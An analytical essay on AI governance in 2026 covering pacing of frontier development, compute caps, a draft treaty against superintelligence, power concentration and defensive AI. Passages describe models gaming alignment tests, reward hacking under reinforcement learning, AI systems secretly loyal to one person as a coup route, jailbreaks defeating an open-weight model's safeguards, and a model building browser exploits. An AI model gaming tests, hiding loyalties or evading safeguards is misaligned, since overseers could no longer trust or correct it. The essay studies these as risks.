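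If an institution still has a secret after removing everything it safely can, a few vetted people may be able to check it on the public's behalf. This works fairly well for a cryptographic flaw because specialists can often confirm an attack by running it or checking a proof, and other specialists would reach the same answer. Everyone else can then act on a short warning.

Confidential outside review works less well for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because the science is young. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to game the tests. Two competent evaluators could therefore see the same confidential evidence and disagree, as METR and Anthropic nearly did over the warning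 threshold. If only one of them publishes an opinion, readers may never learn that the evidence also supports a different one. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers improve the methods, which a small team of reviewers cannot do for a whole field.

Some secrets also become less dangerous with time. Once most systems have moved to post-quantum cryptography, the two companies could publish their methods and dates with much less risk, although messages that thieves copied before the switch might still be readable. Historians and voters could then judge whether the delay was reasonable. The joint statement contains no promise to publish the methods or dates.

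## How slowing AI development can hurt alignment and defense

Embedded evaluators and data center inspections help hold companies and countries to a slowdown, but a slowdown can also do damage. Careful developers may be the only ones who slow down, which would let others take the lead. Alignment researchers may have to wait for the advanced models they need to study, and defenders for better tools. If the limits apply to computing power, companies may put more effort into algorithms, which are harder for outsiders to monitor.

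The severity of each danger depends on who slows down. A unilateral slowdown involves one company, an industry-wide slowdown covers all the frontier companies in one country or a group of allies, and an international slowdown includes both the United States and China.

### What the extra time is for

Slowing down gives researchers more time to make each generation of AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in an essay on restraining AI development that people who accept that humanity might need this extra time to survive, but reject all restraint, have in effect decided to die if it does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that society may need more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

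Carlsmith wants the time gained by slowing AI development to go mainly to alignment research on real AI systems. He doubts that a decades-long ban would hold, because many actors could break it, new political leaders could withdraw from it, and research on algorithms is hard to restrict. He prefers staged rules that would make developers stop at each level of capability until they met a safety standard.

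Time may matter less than how developers use their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can move chips to safety research from serving customers or from capabilities research. In the model, taking them from customer service and doing most of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule that also slows capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every capability, so its results offer little evidence about long delays. In Gan's earlier model of three racing companies, slowing down together was by far the better remedy.

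### Handing over the lead

Carlsmith uses a race between two countries to illustrate the danger of slowing down alone. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if the more careful country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The careful country adds ten percentage points to the risk by dropping out if its rival will rush anyway, but adds forty by rushing if its rival would hold back. The better choice depends on what the rival does, as in the trust dilemma.

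A developer can also slow down without dropping out. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety before anyone overtakes it. Leading American companies are too close together for any of them to do this for long, but as a group they have a larger lead over China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with under a third of its own chips.

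Parrack adds that rushing does not always save time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A lead is also worth little if spies can steal it, and a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security.

An American slowdown might slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The more China's progress depends on copying, the less the United States would fall behind, but if Chinese companies mostly rely on their own research, they would keep gaining on American ones.

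These arguments support an American slowdown of months, or perhaps somewhat longer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and so probably requires an international agreement (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

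In November 2026, safety researchers and commentators argued about whether a single company should stop. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed a campaign that urged people at AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarizes the plan Alexander wanted to keep available, in which careful companies would widen their lead, pause together once AI was about to become truly dangerous, and release the safest system they could just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander ranked this plan second, below a mutual pause that includes governments, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

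Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this plan amounts to the nationalist case for racing in gentler language. In both, people who consider themselves the good side conclude that they should develop advanced AI first. Even if Alexander is right about which companies are careful, his argument is dangerous as a general rule, because any developer that trusts itself can use it, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

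In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a compromise in which a company would stop its frontier training and move the staff to alignment and product work. If this did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training, having lost only part of its lead. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

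An international slowdown removes most of this danger if everyone complies. The remaining danger comes from countries that cheat or never join, so its size depends on how well the parties can verify compliance.

### Alignment research without newer models

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have achieved little because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he writes, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

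Amodei is probably right that researchers could not have studied swarms of deceptive agents in 2023. But weaker models were still useful for alignment research. His company, Anthropic, introduced constitutional AI in 2022, and companies still train models with it. Governments could also have used a pause for work that does not require advanced models, such as designing equipment to verify agreements, which Baker and colleagues still found neglected in early 2025. Amodei also had a stake in the question, because a pause in 2023 would have stopped Anthropic from catching up with OpenAI.

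Even if he is right about 2023, his argument concerns when to slow down. Researchers can learn only from models that exist, but they need time to study each one before the next replaces it. A slowdown delays the next model and gives them longer with the current one. A permanent freeze would harm alignment research most if it stopped development before models were capable enough to be informative. The kind of staged slowdown Carlsmith prefers would let researchers see each new generation eventually.

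Developers can avoid more of the conflict by restricting how they use a new model. A company could let its alignment researchers use the model immediately but bar its use in capabilities research. It could also limit the chips that go to capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%.

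Slowing capabilities research without slowing safety research requires someone to decide which projects count as which. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield likewise prefer restricting some harmless work to letting companies disguise capabilities research as safety research. A project that makes a model better at following complicated instructions might improve both capabilities and safety, so a strict definition could hold it back. A looser definition would protect more alignment research but make the slowdown easier to evade.

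### Waiting for better defenses

Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The Firefox developers' experience with Claude Mythos Preview supports this view, at least for software security. A slowdown in 2025 might have delayed the help they got with security bugs.

Better models help attackers as well as defenders, so a slowdown's effect on defense depends on whether it covers the developers that attackers rely on. Suppose models that anyone can download trail the frontier by nine months. If American companies stop for six months while everyone else continues at full speed, defenders will have only three months with the next dangerous capability before attackers get it. If every developer slows down by the same proportion, this adaptation buffer becomes longer than nine months. If only one company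 slows down, the buffer changes little as long as another frontier company supplies defenders at the usual pace.

Companies can also keep selling their existing models while they slow research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so hospitals and software maintainers could use existing models more. Those models may be enough to fix a large backlog of known types of flaws, but not to find a flaw that only a more capable model could detect. Gan's approach would instead leave some defenders with less computing power, because they are among the customers who would give up chips for safety research.

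Carlsmith also considers dangers unrelated to a slowdown, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that safe superintelligence might reduce. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe without AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For people alive now, the comparable figure is their average yearly chance of dying, about 0.75%.

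Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by two percentage points, and each further year lowers it by half as much as the year before. Delay is then worthwhile for five years by the 0.1% standard and for two by the 0.75% standard. If the risk from other catastrophes rose to 0.6% a year, perhaps because AI had made it easier to engineer pandemics, delay would be worthwhile for only two years instead of five. Carlsmith expects a few years of delay to be worthwhile by this kind of comparison, and potentially quite a bit more, but he assumes an ideal slowdown that everyone joins and that ends when it should.

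### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic would take alone. It had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). In pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text before developers refine it with reinforcement learning. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

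Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Progress depends on computing power and on the work of people and AI systems. Delaying one pretraining run interrupts little of this, because researchers continue to run experiments with help from existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have discovered since November.

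The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The 6% is invented, but it happens to reproduce the project's estimate. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

A waiting period has more effect because it slows the feedback loop every time a better model appears. The project's estimates below are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for waiting periods assume the wait applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

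| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI rapidly improves itself |

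Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research continues with an AI model that is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had calculated 84 days by multiplying 14 days by six generations of models, deliberately favoring Anthropic by assuming that nobody would make progress during the waits. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

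Slowing down can have benefits beyond delaying dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, and work done before a training run may prevent problems that are harder to fix afterwards. But if the project's estimate is roughly right, the delay was too small to test the objections to slowing down. Losing two or three days of progress can hardly have made Anthropic lose its position or left defenders much worse off. A longer or broader slowdown would provide better evidence of both the harm and what researchers can do with the time.

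### From more chips to better algorithms

A limit on computing power could push companies toward research on algorithms, much of which they can do on clusters too small for inspectors to find reliably.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that covered only larger training runs would have missed them.

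However, algorithms already improve quickly without a limit, so this doesn't show that a limit would make them improve faster. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to look for better algorithms. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The effect of a limit therefore depends on what it covers. A limit on large training runs alone could free chips for experiments and speed up algorithmic research, while a cap on all capabilities research would slow algorithmic research too.

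Another option is to limit model performance instead of chips. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss counts as progress whether it comes from more chips or better algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss, on OpenAI's measure, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

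Pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to rely more on this method, which can teach models to pursue a score in ways their developers did not intend. The limit could therefore make alignment harder and progress less visible.

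Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a limit on the size of runs might make them less useful. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient. Davidson nevertheless expects this dependence on scale to be only a small obstacle to AI systems improving their own software without more chips. If so, governments can't rely on such a limit to stop algorithmic progress.

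Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap covers training, experiments, and the AI systems that help with research. Auditors would check company records of how every chip was used. The weak point is that a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody effectively monitors, as Lifland (2026) describes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. In an industry-wide slowdown, auditors with access to a few known companies could make this difficult. An international slowdown also has to deal with small hidden clusters in countries that may be protecting them. A company acting alone can include its own algorithmic research in the pause, although Anthropic did not.

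Better algorithms can also accumulate while companies are not allowed to use them at full scale. When the limit ends, companies can apply them all at once, and capabilities may jump before alignment researchers and defenders have adjusted. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore recommends delaying each new model's internal use while allowing training to continue. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favors combining such a delay with a cap on computing power, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay has more effect later. Raising the cap gradually would make a sudden jump less likely than lifting it on a fixed date.

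## Central control of AI and the concentration of power

A limit on AI development works only if somebody can find and stop the projects that break it. The enforcer must know where the chips are, what they are running and who is doing the research, and must have enough force to back up an order to stop. If the limit lets one project continue, its leaders will also have AI that nobody else may build. Courts, legislatures and rival governments might then be unable to restrain the people in charge. This would be power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others and existing checks can no longer limit that control.

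The coordination-first route leads most directly to concentrated power, but a race could also produce it. Anyone judging a central authority therefore has to compare it with what would probably happen without one.

### Three forms of control

In a licensing state, companies build AI but need the government's permission to train or release the most capable models. Officials could refuse permits to companies that criticize them, or grant permits in return for favors.

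In a single national project, the government brings all frontier development under one organization. Its leaders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it against political opponents or other countries.

The strongest members of an international body that enforces limits on AI could use it to hold weaker members back, and any government could cite its rules to justify spying on its own citizens. Such a body might also build AI itself, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines.

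A ban on superintelligence and a government monopoly on it both centralize control, but the monopoly could leave far fewer people able to refuse orders. An authority that only forbids AI development still depends on inspectors, police and soldiers to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. If the authority builds very powerful AI itself, it might eventually replace those people with machines.

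### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The four researchers, who work at MIRI, concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The cluster rule supports the training limit because 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

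This protection would weaken quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The cluster limit would have to fall equally fast, from 16 chips to less than one within three years, and governments would end up monitoring people's own computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable, so they propose restricting research instead. Officials would then decide which ideas scientists may work on, teach and publish.

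Most of the power would belong to the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that they could later enlarge. The council would set policy and appoint a Director-General to run a technical body of inspectors and experts.

| | The United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors? | Both run their own checks and receive everything the technical body learns | They report their training runs and may contribute intelligence |
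| Who decides? | Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from both must approve every run above 10²² operations | They may suggest changes, which the council can decline |
| Who enforces? | Either may act against a suspected project, and together they can order penalties | They may also act against a suspected project, but the council reviews what they did |
| Who can leave? | Either, with 12 months' notice and after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters | Any member, on the same terms |

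The United States and China can restrain each other under this arrangement, but nobody can restrain them if they act together. They could amend the treaty to allow themselves a joint project while holding everyone else to the old limits. Other members could object at a review conference, held every three years, or leave the treaty without their AI chips.

The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two strongest members. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole council, so either China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own spies, and then on sanctions or force.

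The draft is unusually open about force. Any member may sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers if there is credible evidence that the project is breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence. Members must assume that any unauthorized run above the limits has this aim. Force must be proportionate and a last resort, and members may not use it to change a regime or take territory. The attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. But the council reviews the attack only afterwards, so the attacker could misjudge the evidence and act on it, as American officials did when they misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 invasion.

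Some safeguards limit officials' day-to-day power. Inspectors may not take data out of a training facility. Whistleblowers can get asylum abroad. The Director-General serves at most two four-year terms, and the council can end a term early. In an emergency the Director-General can change the thresholds alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Researchers inside each country have less protection. The draft requires every member to create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punishes forbidden work. Inspectors may interview scientists and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them, so close surveillance would be affordable. They expect governments could add safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency, but leave these to each country.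 One precedent they cite is also a warning, because until 1996 the US government used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, which protects people from surveillance.

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why a monopoly on advanced AI would be more dangerous than a monopoly on most other technologies. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses the best human experts could remove this check in three ways.

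Leaders might openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. For example, a government expecting a war might hurry to deploy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to that person. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until the company's systems were running part of the armed forces. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might have reported it, but that protection weakens as AI takes over AI research and fewer people are involved.

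A few people might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could take control of military robots that others built, or find legal ways to dismantle the checks on their power. A coup might need only a small part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

A single national AI project makes it easier to concentrate power. Without a comparable competitor, outsiders would lack the expertise to find a secret loyalty in the project's models, and the project's own AI auditors might share that loyalty. The project would have little commercial reason to sell access to its best models. The armed forces would have one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all the AI systems they used.

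These mechanisms need AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and two of them also need governments or armies to rely on it heavily. The analysis shows how a coup could happen, but its scenarios are invented and don't measure how likely one is.

### Safeguards for a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a centralized US project safer but takes no position on whether the country should have one. The central safeguard is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give its AI systems wider permissions. Both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative.

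Most of these features are better suited to preventing accidents than to preventing a power grab. Hastings-Woodhouse wants warnings about dangerous capabilities to reach the project's leaders fast, and models this on the system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, that system cut the delay in alerting him from nine and a half hours to under one. Fast warnings help responsible leaders who don't know what their engineers have found, but not if a leader is the one trying to seize power, although the proposal does include a response plan for internal power grabs.

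Under Forethought's proposals, legislators from every major party, independent auditors and many employees would know what the AI can do, what instructions its developers trained it to follow and who is using it. Security measures would have to guard against senior executives as well as foreign spies. No one person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and several AI projects would supply the armed forces. Each of these measures gives more people access to secrets, so protecting a project from its own leaders makes it somewhat easier to steal from.

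### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several separate ones on racing, security and power. A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though regulation might end some of it too. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could enlarge the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might respond by centralizing its own development. The effect on security is also uncertain, because one large project would have more resources for defense but would attract more determined thieves. The clearest effect is that power would become more concentrated.

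The note tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good. It calls this a rough guess and lists ways it could be wrong, one of which concerns the risk of AI takeover, which the note puts below 10%. The table uses invented numbers to show why that estimate matters. It assumes that a merger cuts the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but raises the risk of a human power grab from 2% to 6%. The totals are the sum of the two risks.

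| Takeover risk with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 16% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 42% | 36% |

Someone who puts the takeover risk at 8% should oppose the merger, and someone who puts the risk at 40% should support it, even if they agree on everything else. Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce the risk much, which makes the case against merging stronger than in the table. Scher and colleagues fear takeover far more than Forethought does but reject both options, since they think nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to align it.

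### Licensing in practice in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. Trump's June executive order stated that its voluntary testing framework created no mandatory license. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued that month that a compulsory system would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it.

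By the end of June the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its two newest models. It had also pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few organizations that officials had vetted. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to get wider access approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

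Critics on both the right and the left said the result was not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it an involuntary system of approval before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Officials reportedly finished the unpublished framework in August. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, said it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

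Even if the legal argument about statutes is right, it may offer little protection. A court can block an unlawful demand only if somebody challenges it, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to comply. Unwritten rules also make a challenge harder, because a company can't easily show that officials misapplied a standard it has never seen. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based".

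The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The administration might begin with requests that serve the public and move on to controlling models' output. This is a prediction. The June restrictions are evidence of the government's leverage, but because they had a stated security purpose, they don't establish that anyone abused it.

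Much of this danger comes from secrecy and discretion, which a good statute could reduce. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In American law, such protections typically include clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt court review. They would slow the government somewhat and might require it to reveal part of its evidence of danger.

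### Who should set the pace

Amodei's November plan would write more of this into law by requiring outside testing and letting the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry steering the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The charge is partly plausible. For instance, Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

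*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's September essay. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way.

Karpf expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence because of pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there, and that matching those salaries will probably mean depending on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001. He thinks outside monitoring works only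 if the government enforces it and can threaten heavy fines.

Karpf's remedy for capture is therefore a stronger government, which is what worries people about a licensing state. Public enforcement would make evaluators less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on whoever controls the enforcement agency. Congress could reduce both problems by writing the criteria itself, funding the evaluators through a fee on all frontier companies, and letting courts review the agency's decisions. Legislators would still have to update the criteria as AI changed, and the agency would enforce outdated criteria until they did.

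A rule can protect the public and also help the company that proposed it, so the company's profit is weak evidence against the rule. Asking who bears the burden is more informative. A power to block dangerous training runs would mainly burden the leading developers, including Anthropic. Compulsory risk assessments could burden small companies more, unless the law exempted those whose models were far behind the frontier.

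### When a race also ends with one winner

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their treaty but argue that the current course is more dangerous. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. Halting development would give societies time to create institutions that could govern superintelligence.

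Forethought describes several pressures that could leave one developer far ahead even without government intervention. The cost of training keeps rising, and one estimate put the largest run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company to automate AI research might also gain a large lead, which it could extend by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

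A single winner is not certain, however. Forethought points out that if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market has room for at least two developers. A government could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. Another option is to make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, which would limit its lead. Such rules need a government strong enough to impose them on the world's most powerful company, so even keeping power dispersed requires some central authority.

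The reply therefore refutes the assumption that power stays dispersed if governments leave AI alone. It doesn't show that a particular authority would be safer than a race. That depends on how likely each is to produce unchecked rulers and how hard those rulers would be to remove.

Later governments could reform or abolish a treaty that prevented superintelligence, because the officials running it would be human and would need other humans' cooperation. By contrast, the owner of an obedient superintelligence might never face a serious challenge again. A national project that builds superintelligence carries the same risk, because its leaders would be in much the same position as a winning company's, except that they would owe their jobs to a government. Even a treaty would be hard to undo in a country where the police already used present-day AI to find and silence opponents.

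### Dividing and limiting the authority

One remedy is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of being willing to shut down a harmless project for political reasons, and a 90% chance of acting in time against a dangerous one. If the bodies decide independently and all must agree, the combined chances are as follows.

| Bodies that must agree | Harmless project shut down | Dangerous project stopped in time |
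|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |

The chance of abuse falls much faster than enforcement weakens. But if one president appoints the heads of all three bodies, the chance of abuse could stay close to 10%, and the delays would remain. A missed danger might also be far worse than a wrongful shutdown, in which case the drop in enforcement from 90% to 73% could be too large to accept.

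Lawmakers could reduce that drawback by letting one body stop a project briefly and requiring the others to approve any longer stop. The treaty's 30-day emergency changes work similarly. A company might still lose a month to a mistaken or malicious order, and officials could evade the limit by reissuing the order unless the law required new evidence each time.

The draft treaty limits what the authority may regulate by restricting work on more capable general systems and largely leaving alone AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis. Its numerical thresholds also leave officials little room to favor their friends. But Scher and colleagues chose a very broad definition of AI because developers could escape a narrow one by switching to new methods. They also let the technical body adjust thresholds and redraw the boundaries of forbidden research, subject to the council's veto.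 If the computation needed to build a given system keeps falling threefold a year, then after two years a fixed threshold would permit systems that once required nine times that threshold. An adjustable threshold stays effective, but it allows the authority's powers to grow without a new treaty.

The draft treaty has no end date and can be relaxed only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely. If the treaty expired every five years unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by not renewing it. That would protect people from a permanent authority, but it would also encourage each country to prepare for a race as the date approached, perhaps by stockpiling chips or withholding research results. Governments could limit this risk by letting the powers most open to abuse, such as monitoring individual researchers, expire early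 while the limits on large training runs continued.

Supervising several AI projects instead of permitting only one would preserve competitors that could expose each other's misconduct. Forethought suggests that each project might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. In another Forethought design, one project would do the expensive initial training and the safety testing, then share its models with several companies that would adapt and sell them. This second design would reduce the pressure to race, but it would preserve less independent expertise, and a secret loyalty inserted during the initial training could reach every company's products.

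More projects also give thieves more chances to steal model weights. If each of three projects had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 6%, and one theft is enough to put a dangerous model outside the regulator's control. The government would have to protect and inspect three sites to a standard that experts doubt any company now meets. The number of projects it should permit therefore depends partly on how many it can secure. If it can secure only one, protection against a coup has to come from that project's board and auditors, and from the legislators who oversee them.

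## Spreading defensive AI while limiting dangerous capabilities

If a government lets only a few well-guarded projects hold powerful AI, hospitals and volunteer programmers can't use it to repair their software. But attackers can also use a model that finds software flaws, and each additional user or copy gives them another way to get it.

The danger of spreading a defensive model depends on whether new users receive access to it or a copy of its weights. Suppose a company keeps a model on its own computers and lets 1,000 organizations use it, each with a 0.1% chance per month of losing its password to a criminal. There is then a 63% chance that a criminal gets at least one password in a given month. The company can still notice the misuse and cancel the password, but it would have no way to revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

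In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

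Publishing a security fix can help attackers before the fix reaches users. The research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, and similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed.

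### Defenses that do not double as weapons

Some protective measures give attackers almost no help. Masks, for example, can protect against both natural and engineered viruses, but they don't help anyone make a virus. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing a universal flu vaccine. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in biosecurity.

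| Defense | What an attacker could gain from it | Main obstacle to spreading it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds software flaws | A list of flaws to attack | Misuse and leaks |
| Published software fixes | Clues to flaws on computers without the fix | Slow installation |
| AI that helps virologists | Possibly, help with making a pathogen | Misuse and leaks |
| Disease monitoring | Little, apart from where coverage is poor | Money and cooperation between agencies |
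| Masks and other protective equipment | Almost nothing | Money and storage |

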